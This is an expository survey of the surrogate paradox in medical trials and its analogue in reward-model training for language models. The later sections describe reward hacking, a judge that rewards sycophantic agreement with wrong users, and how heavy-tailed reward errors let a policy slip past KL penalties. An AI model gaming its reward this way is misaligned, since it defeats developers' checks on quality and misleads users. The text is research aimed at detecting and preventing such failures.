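A confounder can produce the same result even when the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome. Let *U* be a patient's general health, and suppose *S* = *U* + *A* and *Y* = 2*U* − 0.5*S*. Healthier patients have higher *S* and better outcomes, so surrogate and outcome rise together within each treatment group, even though raising *S* is harmful. The treatment raises *S* by 1 and leaves *U* unchanged, so *Y* again falls by 0.5. Substituting *S* − *A* for *U* gives *Y* = 1.5*S* − 2*A*, which has the same form as the direct-effect equation,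 *Y* = *S* − 1.5*A*. A researcher who measures only treatment, surrogate and outcome therefore can't tell whether the treatment did harm directly or by raising *S*.

The paradox can also arise because effects don't chain. Suppose that raising *S* by 1 raises *Y* by 3 in half of the patients and lowers it by 1 in the other half, an average of +1. Suppose also that the treatment raises *S* by 1, but only in the half that it hurts, an average of +0.5. Both average effects are positive, yet the treatment lowers *Y* by 0.5 on average, because the only patients it changes are those whom the change harms. Writing τ for the effect on an individual patient, the average effect on the outcome here is

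E[τ(*A*→*S*) · τ(*S*→*Y*)] = E[τ(*A*→*S*)] · E[τ(*S*→*Y*)] + Cov(τ(*A*→*S*), τ(*S*→*Y*)).

In the example this is 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5. Multiplying the two averages gives the right answer only if the covariance is zero.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces an example of the paradox from Chen and colleagues, which uses made-up numbers for a drug against irregular heartbeats. The surrogate is whether the patient's heartbeat is regular, and the drug affects survival only through this surrogate.

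| Patients | Share | Regular without drug | Regular with drug | Survive if irregular | Survive if regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 30% | 98% | 79% | 0% | 98% |
| Resilient | 70% | 2% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

The drug raises the share of patients with a regular heartbeat by 62 percentage points, and a regular heartbeat raises survival by 30 points on average. But the drug lowers survival by 4.9 points, from 97.4% to 92.5%. Nearly all the patients whose heartbeat it corrects are resilient and would have survived anyway, while it worsens the heartbeat of the vulnerable patients who need a regular one to survive. Vulnerability is a confounder because it affects both heartbeat and survival. It also explains why the drug's benefit to heartbeat and the heartbeat's benefit to survival occur in different patients.

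### Perfect correlation is not enough

These failures can happen even when the surrogate's correlation with the true outcome is close to 1. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) shows this with a graph that has the surrogate on the horizontal axis and the true outcome on the vertical axis. If the two are perfectly correlated within each arm of a trial (the treated group or the control group), each arm's patients lie on a straight line. But the arms can have different lines, because a correlation of 1 doesn't determine how steep or how high a line is.

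Baker and Kramer's example is aspirin and adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer. Two randomised trials had found that aspirin reduces adenomas. Suppose 30% of untreated people get adenomas and a tenth of those adenomas become cancers, so 3% of people get cancer. If a treatment cuts adenomas to 20% but a fifth of those become cancers, 4% get cancer. That could happen if the treatment prevented mostly harmless adenomas. To show that such a pattern is plausible, Baker and Kramer point to a trial of the drug finasteride in which the treated men had fewer prostate cancers but a larger share of high-grade ones. The trial doesn't prove a reversal, because it compared cancers and not deaths from cancer.

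If the two lines coincide, a change in the average surrogate always moves the average outcome in the direction given by the line's slope. Researchers can also infer the sign correctly if they can predict both lines accurately from earlier studies. Baker and Kramer consider this rare in practice because each earlier study tested a somewhat different treatment and probably produced a different line.

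### What the older criteria miss

Before 2007, statisticians had proposed three main definitions of a good surrogate. The statistical criterion, which Ross Prentice introduced in 1989, requires the outcome to be independent of the treatment once the surrogate is known. The principal criterion requires that patients whose surrogate would be the same with or without treatment also have the same distribution of outcomes either way. The strong criterion requires the treatment's entire effect on the outcome to pass through the surrogate.

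Chen and colleagues showed that the paradox can occur under each of the three criteria. The following example satisfies all three. Suppose *Y* equals *S* up to a ceiling of 1, with no confounder and no direct effect. Every untreated patient has *S* = 1, so *Y* = 1. The treatment lowers *S* to 0 in half of the patients and raises it to 4 in the other half. The average surrogate doubles from 1 to 2, and the average outcome drops from 1 to 0.5. Raising *S* never lowers a patient's *Y* in this example, but the patients whose *S* rises to 4 gain nothing because *Y* is already at its ceiling, so they don't offset the losses in the other half.

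A yes-or-no surrogate has no ceiling to exploit, and the statistical criterion is enough as long as surrogate and outcome are positively associated. The heartbeat drug shows that the strong criterion is not enough. The drug meets that criterion because it affects survival only through the heartbeat, but it fails the statistical criterion badly. Among patients with an irregular heartbeat, 97% survive without the drug but only 10% with it, since almost all those whose heartbeat is still irregular on the drug are vulnerable. The heartbeat is a collider, a common effect of drug and vulnerability, so comparing patients with the same heartbeat mixes the drug's effect with that of vulnerability. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) makes the general point that full mediation implies the statistical condition only if nothing confounds surrogate and outcome.

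The principal criterion restricts only what happens to patients whose surrogate the treatment doesn't change. It leaves out the patients whose surrogate does change, who matter most because a surrogate is useful for predicting what happens to them.

### Conditions that do secure the sign

VanderWeele gave sufficient conditions that work even when the treatment has a direct effect. Let *W* be the variables that confound surrogate and outcome. As Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, state them, the conditions are:

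(a) E(*Y* | *a*, *s*, *w*) is non-decreasing in *a* and in *s*, for all *w*;

(b) P(*S* > *s* | *a*, *w*) is non-decreasing in *a*, for all *s* and *w*.

Among patients who are alike on every confounder, treatment must not worsen the outcome at a given surrogate value, a higher surrogate must not go with a worse outcome, and treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards or leave it unchanged. First, switching from control to treatment while holding the surrogate's distribution fixed can't lower the average outcome, because the expected outcome doesn't decrease in *a*. Then, moving the surrogate's distribution up can't lower it either, because the expected outcome doesn't decrease in *s*. Averaging over *W* gives the effect in the whole population, provided that the treatment was randomised.

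Each earlier example breaks one of these conditions. The direct effect of −1.5 makes the outcome worse at a given surrogate value. In the confounder example, a higher surrogate goes with a worse outcome among equally healthy patients. The heartbeat drug violates (b) because it lowers the chance of a regular heartbeat among vulnerable patients. The treatment in the ceiling example also violates (b).

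In a new randomised trial, researchers can determine whether (b) holds if they have measured *W*, because (b) involves only the surrogate. Checking (a) also requires outcomes from both arms, which would make the surrogate unnecessary. If a confounder is unmeasured, researchers cannot fully check either condition.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives another set of conditions, which does not involve the confounders: within each arm, a higher surrogate goes with a better outcome; treatment shifts the surrogate's distribution upwards; and at any given surrogate value, treated patients do better than untreated ones. All three concern only distributions that a randomised trial reveals, so a trial that measures both surrogate and outcome can test them. The third condition rules out both *Y* = *S* − 1.5*A* and *Y* = 1.5*S* − 2*A*, whichever mechanism causes the harm.

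Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, distinguish an old study, which has both surrogate and outcome, from a new study, which has only the surrogate. Researchers can test all the conditions in the old study, but they need them to hold in the new one. Meeting the conditions in the old study protects the new one only if the relation between surrogate and outcome is exactly the same in both, which Hsiao and colleagues think is unlikely. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) calls it arguably irrelevant whether the conditions held in the validation study. That seems too strong, because a surrogate that failed there would be a poor candidate for the next trial. Failure doesn't prove harm, though, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

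### Reversals in real trials

The clearest real case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), the trial tested whether suppressing them would improve survival. Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, describes an initial open-label phase in which researchers gave every patient a drug to identify those who responded. Only responders entered the randomised comparison of drug and placebo.

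After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The drugs also increased the kind of death that suppression was supposed to prevent. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that at one year, 93% of patients on the drugs had avoided cardiac arrest and death from arrhythmia, compared with 96% on placebo. The investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine, until excess deaths ended that comparison too in August 1991.

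CAST inspired Chen and colleagues' heartbeat example, but their mechanism probably doesn't explain the deaths in the trial. Their imaginary drug makes the heartbeat worse in the vulnerable patients, whereas CAST had screened for people in whom the drug suppressed the extra beats. A direct toxic effect is a more natural explanation, though the trial didn't establish how the drugs killed people.

The evidence from hormone replacement is weaker. Observational studies had suggested that hormone therapy after menopause cut the risk of coronary heart disease by 40 to 50%. The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen plus progestin or to placebo. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reports that in a subsample tested after one year, harmful LDL cholesterol had fallen by 12.7% relative to placebo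 and protective HDL cholesterol had risen by 7.3%. Coronary disease was nevertheless more common in the hormone group, with 188 cases compared with 147 on placebo.

The first report, *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002), gave a hazard ratio of 1.29, meaning that at any given time women on hormones developed coronary disease at 1.29 times the rate of the others. The final analysis lowered it to 1.24, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.60 after adjustment for the repeated looks at the data during the trial. That interval rules out the large benefit suggested by cholesterol levels and the observational studies, but it narrowly includes no effect. The evidence of harm is stronger for the first year, when the hazard ratio was 1.81 (interval 1.09 to 3.01). Hormones also raised two other surrogates, triglycerides and systolic blood pressure,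 so someone who had looked beyond cholesterol would have had some warning.

Oestrogen alone gave a different result. In a parallel trial of 10,739 women who had had hysterectomies, *Conjugated equine estrogens and coronary heart disease* reported 201 coronary events on the hormone and 217 on placebo. Baker and Kramer note that statins lower both cholesterol and the rate of heart attacks. They suspect that combined hormone therapy causes harm by making blood clot more easily, which a cholesterol test doesn't detect. Cholesterol can therefore be a good surrogate for one class of drug and predict the wrong direction of effect for another, even in the same kind of patient.

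Many surrogates fail without reversing. Hsiao and colleagues cite aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that US regulators approved because it cleared plaque from the brain. It turned out not to affect how patients fared, and its manufacturer withdrew it. They also cite a case where the surrogate worked. Regulators approved the diabetes drug Jardiance for lowering blood glucose, and two years later it proved to reduce cardiovascular deaths.

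### Harm behind a positive average

A treatment that helps on average can still harm many people, and a surrogate can hide this too. Ma and colleagues define an individual surrogate paradox. In its simplest form, the treatment doesn't worsen anyone's surrogate, and improving the surrogate doesn't worsen anyone's outcome, yet the treatment still worsens the outcome for some people. They suggest the blood thinner warfarin as a possible case, since it prevents strokes but can cause fatal bleeding.

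In their numerical example, the treatment raises the rate of good outcomes by 3 percentage points, yet 23.5% of people do worse on it than they would have without it, which implies that 26.5% do better. The example satisfies the statistical criterion exactly, because in both arms half of the people with a bad surrogate and three quarters of those with a good one have good outcomes. VanderWeele's conditions don't exclude this paradox either, because they constrain averages. Of the criteria Ma and colleagues examined, only a strong surrogate with two values excludes it without further assumptions.

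A trial can't measure the 23.5% directly, because each patient is either treated or not. The same average effect of 3 points could come from 3% of people benefiting and nobody being harmed. Researchers can calculate only upper and lower limits for the share harmed.

### Ruling the paradox out, or estimating its risk

Yin and colleagues looked for a criterion that researchers can check in the usual situation, where the new trial measures only the surrogate. They assume that surrogate and outcome each have two values, 0 and 1, and that the treatment acts only through the surrogate. They also assume that an earlier study has supplied surrogate and outcome data for the control treatment, and that the surrogate's average causal effect on the outcome, γ, is known. The paradox is then impossible if γ exceeds the smaller of two quantities:

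2P(*Y* = 1, *S* = 1 | *A* = 0) + P(*Y* = 0, *S* = 0 | *A* = 0)

P(*S* = 0 | *A* = 1) + P(*Y* = 1, *S* = 1 | *A* = 0)

The lower expression comes from bounding the share of good outcomes in each arm. A share *p*₁ of patients would have good outcomes if every patient had a good surrogate, and a share *p*₀ would if every patient had a bad one, so γ = *p*₁ − *p*₀. At worst, a good outcome is lost in every treated patient whose surrogate stays bad, so at least *p*₁ − P(*S* = 0 | *A* = 1) of the treated patients do well. In the control arm, at most *p*₀ + P(*Y* = 1, *S* = 1 | *A* = 0) do well. If γ exceeds the lower expression, the minimum for the treated patients is higher than the maximum for the control arm, so the treatment must help.

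For the heartbeat drug, γ is 0.301 and the threshold is 0.372, so the criterion correctly does not rule out the paradox. In another example from Yin and colleagues, γ is 0.575 against a threshold of 0.486, and the treatment does help. They prove that when γ falls short of the threshold, some process with the paradox would produce the same data. They construct a pair of such processes in which the treatment raises the share of patients with a good surrogate from 60% to 70% and γ is 0.2, but in one it raises good outcomes by 14 points and in the other it lowers them by 10. Knowing only that γ is positive is never enough to rule out the paradox, whatever the data look like.

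The criterion is hard to meet. When Yin and colleagues applied it to intensive blood pressure treatment for people with diabetes, they estimated that normal blood pressure raises ten-year survival by 1.35 percentage points. Ruling out the paradox would have required an increase of 68.8 points, or 92.7 if the treatment could also affect survival directly. Given the 1.35-point estimate, the treatment could change ten-year survival by anywhere from −33 to +17 points. These data leave the sign of the effect open, but they don't suggest that the treatment is harmful. Yin and colleagues recommend that trials of such drugs also record deaths.

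A researcher with data from many past trials can estimate the probability of harm instead of requiring a guarantee against it. Michael Elliott and colleagues developed methods, later extended in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, that model each trial's effects on the surrogate and the outcome as a pair drawn from a bell-shaped joint distribution. Suppose past trials suggest that the effect on the outcome averages half the effect on the surrogate, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new treatment that raises the surrogate by 1 then has about a 16% chance of harming patients, and one that raises it by 2 has about a 2% chance. A related measure, the surrogate threshold effect, is the smallest improvement in the surrogate that predicts a non-negative effect on the outcome. In this example, it would be about 1.6 for 95% confidence.

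These methods need many trials of similar treatments, and Baker and Kramer warn that there are rarely enough, so the uncertainty can be very large. For researchers with a single earlier study, Hsiao and colleagues propose simulating many slightly altered versions of the earlier relation between surrogate and outcome, and computing the treatment's effect under each. If even small alterations often make the effect negative, the conclusion is fragile. The result depends on which alterations the researchers allow, and a trial without outcomes can't show whether the real change was larger. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, are more cautious and give the surrogate less weight when the data are compatible with harm.

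### From drugs to training updates

For an oversight signal, the treatment is a training update or a switch to a new model, the surrogate is the score, and the outcome is the target. An update has a direct effect on the target if it improves an answer's style, which raises the reward model's score, and also makes the model invent more sources, which the score doesn't reflect. In the simulation of a reward model that learned to reward length, user engagement was the confounder.

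For models that are already good, the most common problem may be that an intervention mainly affects cases where the signal and the target disagree. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives an example. A user states a tentative belief in a wrong answer, and the model under study, Qwen3.8-27B, has a factual text that lets it answer correctly almost every time. A judge model has instructions to give +1 to a response that reinforces the user's belief, 0 to a neutral or politely corrective one, and −1 to a hostile one. A judge that follows these instructions scores the wrong answer higher than a polite correction. When users are right, agreeing with them is also correct, but a model that knows the answer already does so, and training can raise its score only slightly. Most of the possible score increase comes from cases where users are wrong and a higher score means a worse answer.

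The mapping is loose in one respect that changes which of the medical results apply. Lowering a patient's blood pressure does something to the patient. Changing the number that a reward model prints does nothing to the answer. The update changes the answer, and the answer then determines both score and quality:

update → answer → score

update → answer → quality

The score therefore has no causal effect on quality unless someone acts on it, for example by sending a flagged transcript to a reviewer. Yin and colleagues' γ is zero, and the strong criterion can't hold if quality changes at all. The conditions that use only observed distributions still make sense. A developer can ask whether higher-scoring answers are better under both the old and the new model, whether the new model's scores are higher across the whole distribution, and whether its answers are at least as good as the old model's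 at the same score. The last question matters most, and comparing the two models' average scores doesn't answer it.

Developers also have an advantage over doctors, because they can give the same prompt to two models, while a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. By grading both answers, a developer can estimate the share of prompts on which the update made things worse, which Ma and colleagues could only bound. Random variation between samples still adds noise to the comparison. Each past update whose real quality was graded also provides a pair of effects for the meta-analytic methods, and a company that trains often could collect more pairs than most fields of medicine.

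That record would be less reassuring than it looks, because the policy (the model under training) tries many responses and the training algorithm reinforces whichever ones score well. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term reward gaming for cases where an agent finds an unintended way to raise its reward. Drug companies also screen compounds on surrogates, but encainide was the same molecule at the end of CAST as at the beginning. Training keeps changing a policy in whatever direction raises the score, so the result of a check made after one update may no longer hold after the next thousand.

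## Does optimising against a reward model make the correlation negative?

When developers train a policy for too long against a reward model, its reward keeps rising while its answers get worse. People often say that reward and quality have become negatively correlated, which conflates two claims. The first is that later checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training) have a higher average reward and a lower average quality than earlier ones. The second is that, among the outputs of a single checkpoint, those with higher rewards tend to be worse. Researchers have seen the first pattern many times. They have measured the correlation within a checkpoint less often, and have mostly found it positive or close to zero.

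### Quality rises and then falls

The best-known curves come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the large one, whose score they call the gold reward.

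They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the optimised policy's outputs, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old probability, and its unit is the nat. Best-of-*n* selection has a divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 10 nats for the largest *n* they tried, 60,000. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gain in gold reward followed

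*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* selection, and

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and β was smaller for larger ones.

The small reward model's own score keeps rising with *d*, so the slope of gold reward against that score turns negative where *R* peaks. This can happen long before optimisation does any net harm. For best-of-*n*, the derivative of *R* is α − 2β*d*, so *R* peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at *d* = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, *R* peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-*n* selection works best at *n* ≈ 150, but its answers don't become worse than unselected ones until *n* reaches about 24 million.

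Ordinary noise doesn't explain the decline. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward *X* plus independent noise *Z*, and both are normally distributed. Then the expected true reward rises by Var(*X*)/(Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)) for each extra point of score, which is never negative. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop improving beyond the lengths in that data.

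The language models in those experiments are now old and small. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They prove that the gain in true reward can be at most

σ√(2·min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt. In their experiments, the highest gain from best-of-*n* selection grew in line with √log *M*. For the smallest reward model this fitted about as well as log *M* and far better than √*M* or *M*. The returns to more data are therefore small. With *p* = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises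 the limit by 38%. Aouad and colleagues advise letting the divergence grow with log *M*, so ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more nats.

Their theory explains why gains level off, but not why quality falls. The reward model in their proof gives each response its exact expected true reward, given the comparisons. Optimising harder against such a model never lowers the average true reward. A decline requires a reward model that systematically overrates some outputs.

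Quality also declines in other kinds of training. Some methods skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. Correcting for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model that had learned only from an expert model's numerical scores led to overoptimisation within 200 training steps in every round. One that had also learned from the expert's written feedback was much more resistant to overoptimisation.

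### When the slope and the correlation agree

In the idealised form of training introduced earlier, the slope between neighbouring checkpoints and the relation within a checkpoint have the same sign. Let *r* be the reward, *q* the quality and *t* the strength of the optimisation, so that training weights each response by e^(*tr*). For a single prompt, differentiating the averages gives

d E[*r*]/d*t* = Var(*r*)

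d E[*q*]/d*t* = Cov(*q*, *r*),

with the variance and covariance taken among the current policy's responses. Dividing one by the other shows that, from one checkpoint to the next, quality changes by Cov(*q*, *r*)/Var(*r*) per unit of reward. That is also the slope of the regression line through the current responses. Quality therefore begins to fall exactly when the covariance becomes negative.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* derives a similar result for a step of reinforcement learning. A response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. The change in true reward is approximately the product of a response's advantages under the true reward and the reward model, averaged over prompts. The paper warns that correlating raw rewards pooled across prompts may mislead, as in the earlier example of easy and hard tasks.

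Real training also departs from the ideal because the same network answers every prompt. An update that raises the reward on one prompt changes the answers to others, in ways that the covariance on those prompts doesn't predict.

### Three outputs

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a simple example in which a policy answers a prompt with one of three outputs. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature, which output C has a lot of.

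| Output | Starting probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Gans notes that reward and acceptability are positively related at the start, and that average acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4 as optimisation becomes unlimited. Applying idealised training to the same numbers gives the steps in between.

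| Strength *t* | Share of B | Share of C | Average reward | Average acceptability | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.70 |
| 28.6 | 2% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.622 | 0.850 | −0.80 |
| 100 | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | −1.00 |
| 200 | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | −1.00 |

The reward model is the same in every row. It correctly scores A above B and wrongly scores C above A. At first C is too rare to matter, so A and B determine the correlation. Training removes B quickly because its reward is well below A's, while C gains on A slowly because its reward is only 0.02 higher. Once only A and C remain, the correlation is negative because the reward model ranks them in the wrong order.

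Acceptability peaks where the correlation crosses zero, as the covariance formula requires. At a strength of 100, the correlation is −1, but the policy is still better than the one training started from. It becomes worse only beyond a strength of about 121. The correlation of −1 at strength 100 is therefore a good reason to stop training, but not to conclude that training has done more harm than good.

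Best-of-*n* selection on the same three outputs can lower average acceptability without changing the correlation. Average acceptability is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98^*n* − 0.3 × 0.49^*n*. It peaks at 0.844 when *n* is 4 and drops below the original 0.743 once *n* reaches 19, because a larger sample is more likely to contain C. The policy that generates the candidates never changes, so the correlation across its outputs stays at 0.88. A developer who checked the reward model on a random sample of candidates would find it excellent at every *n*.

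### What happens in experiments

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found positive correlations alongside reward hacking (high reward for behaviour the designers didn't want). They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. For five of the nine, more capable agents earned a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the behaviour changed abruptly at some level of capability. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones kept highway traffic fast by stopping the car on the ramp forever.

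Pan and colleagues then ran each policy 30 times and correlated the two rewards across the runs. They compared a checkpoint from the first 1% of training with the one that earned the highest flawed reward. The correlation was usually lower for the trained policy but still clearly positive, except in the merging task, where it was negative. The pairs of rewards with negative correlations also showed the most reward hacking.

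The pandemic task suggests why a positive correlation offers little protection. The flawed reward left out the political cost of restrictions but shared its other terms, health and the economy, with the true reward. A run with a bad outbreak would score poorly on both rewards, whatever the policy did. A policy that imposes early restrictions in every run incurs the political cost every time. This lowers the average true reward but hardly affects the correlation, which depends only on differences between runs. The result resembles the surrogate paradox.

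In *Better Call Reward*, the legal model's accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7% as its proxy reward rose. The proxy and true reward were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of −0.020 at the end of training.

Most of the lost accuracy came from missing answers. The share of responses ending with the required yes or no fell from 90% before training to 11% afterwards. Responses were limited to 256 tokens and the trained model used nearly all of them, so it may have reached the limit before answering. The study's true reward gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On that scale the fall was only from about 0.10 to 0.03, because missing answers replaced wrong ones as well as right ones. The slope between checkpoints therefore looks steep or almost flat depending on how one scores a missing answer. The researchers trained one model once, so the exact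 numbers could differ on another run.

Neither study measured the covariance within each prompt, which is what idealised training responds to. Pan and colleagues pooled runs with different starting conditions, and *Better Call Reward* pooled different legal questions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) looks at individual completions. In its illustration, the proxy advantage and true advantage have opposite signs for two completions, so training pushes the policy the wrong way on them even though the reward model is right about others. According to the paper, true quality degrades most when the reward model has learned from little preference data.

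### Defining reward hacking by correlation

Reward hacking is hard to define. Training a policy on the true reward multiplied by −1 lowers the true reward, but few people would say that the policy had exploited a reasonable reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. The proxy reward must correlate positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

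This definition does not refer to the correlation after training. In the three-output example, reward hacking begins at a strength of about 121, long after the correlation has turned negative. Under best-of-*n* selection, it begins at 19 candidates, when the candidates' correlation is still 0.88. The legal model is a doubtful case, because its proxy may never have correlated with the true reward.

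The definition leads to a guarantee. Rescale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 on the base policy's behaviour, and let ρ be their correlation there. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error with variance 1 that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy can raise the proxy by raising the true reward or by raising the average error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can rise by at most √χ². Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average over the base policy's behaviour of (new probability/old probability − 1)². Rearranging gives

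gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · (gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)).

A developer can calculate the right-hand side without measuring true reward under the new policy. If the result is positive, true reward has risen. In the three-output example, ρ is 0.88, and at a strength of 100 the bound guarantees that acceptability has risen by at least 0.039. The actual rise is 0.041, even though the correlation among the current outputs is −1.

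Laidlaw and colleagues apply the bound by subtracting a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy reward during training. The penalty can be smaller when the proxy's correlation on the base policy is higher. For agents that act over many steps, they compute the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which are the distributions of situations and actions each policy encounters. Penalising only differences in the choice of action can miss harm that builds up over time. In the glucose task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step left patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

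They tested this in five environments, with the following median true rewards over five training runs (higher is better).

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with KL penalty on actions | Proxy with χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
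| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In all five settings, training on the proxy without a penalty did far worse than the base policy, and training with the χ² penalty did better. For the chatbot, the χ² penalty beat the KL penalty that developers normally use by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Each method's result uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer wouldn't have in practice. The chatbot's "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, and the researchers found that a policy could hack that too with enough optimisation.

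### Why a KL penalty can fail

The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of how much more likely a policy makes an output, so a policy can make a rare output far more likely and incur only a small penalty. Suppose the base policy gives an output a probability of one in a million and training raises this to 1%. The KL divergence is about 0.08 nats, but the χ² divergence is about 100.

A KL penalty can fail if the reward model makes enormous errors on rare outputs. Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/*T*³ chance of an error larger than *T*. A policy that devotes 1% of its outputs to those with errors above 1,000 raises its average reward by about 10 or more, while its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.15 nats. If it instead devotes 0.01% of its outputs to errors above a million, the reward rises by at least 100 and the divergence falls to 0.003 nats. No penalty proportional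 to the KL divergence can stop this. Quality hardly changes, because nearly all the outputs are the same as before. A χ² penalty would be much harder to outweigh, since √χ² is about 316 in the 1% case.

If the error has a light tail, extreme outputs are too rare for this to work. If the chance of an error above *T* is e^(−*T*), devoting 1% of outputs to errors above 1,000 adds about 10 nats of KL divergence and raises the average reward by roughly the same amount.

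In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that with heavy-tailed error, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward with no more true utility than the base model. This failure removes the benefit of training, but it doesn't by itself make the correlation negative, because the overrated outputs can be of average quality. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed, loosening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high utility. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they caution that this may not last, since heavy tails are common in real-world data.

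Light-tailed error alone doesn't make optimisation safe. The three rewards in Gans's example all lie between 0 and 1, yet loosening the penalty still ruins the policy, because the reward model overrates the worst output most. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the effect of a reward model's errors grows exponentially as developers relax the penalty, and cites a proof that aggressive optimisation inevitably lowers true reward. Given the result for light-tailed error, this decline can't be inevitable for every imperfect reward model. It depends on how large the errors are on the outputs that training will favour, and whether those outputs are bad.

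In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty's strength, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Such a penalty keeps a policy from moving far past the point where gold reward peaks, but it doesn't raise the peak.

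### Labelling the outputs that training will favour

Developers can instead correct the reward model where it is wrong, often by asking experts to grade a sample of the current policy's outputs and then adjusting the reward model to match their grades. But a sample of typical outputs rarely contains the ones that the reward model overrates. In the three-output example, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing no C.

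*How to post-train on a surrogate* proposes a different way to choose outputs for grading, called envelope sampling. It starts from the policy that would result from training on the current judge, the language model that supplies the reward. It then samples each output in proportion to the highest probability that output would have after training on any reward function within a set distance of the judge. In practice, a developer can draw outputs from the judge-trained policy and randomly reject some of the common ones, so that rarer outputs make up more of the sample.

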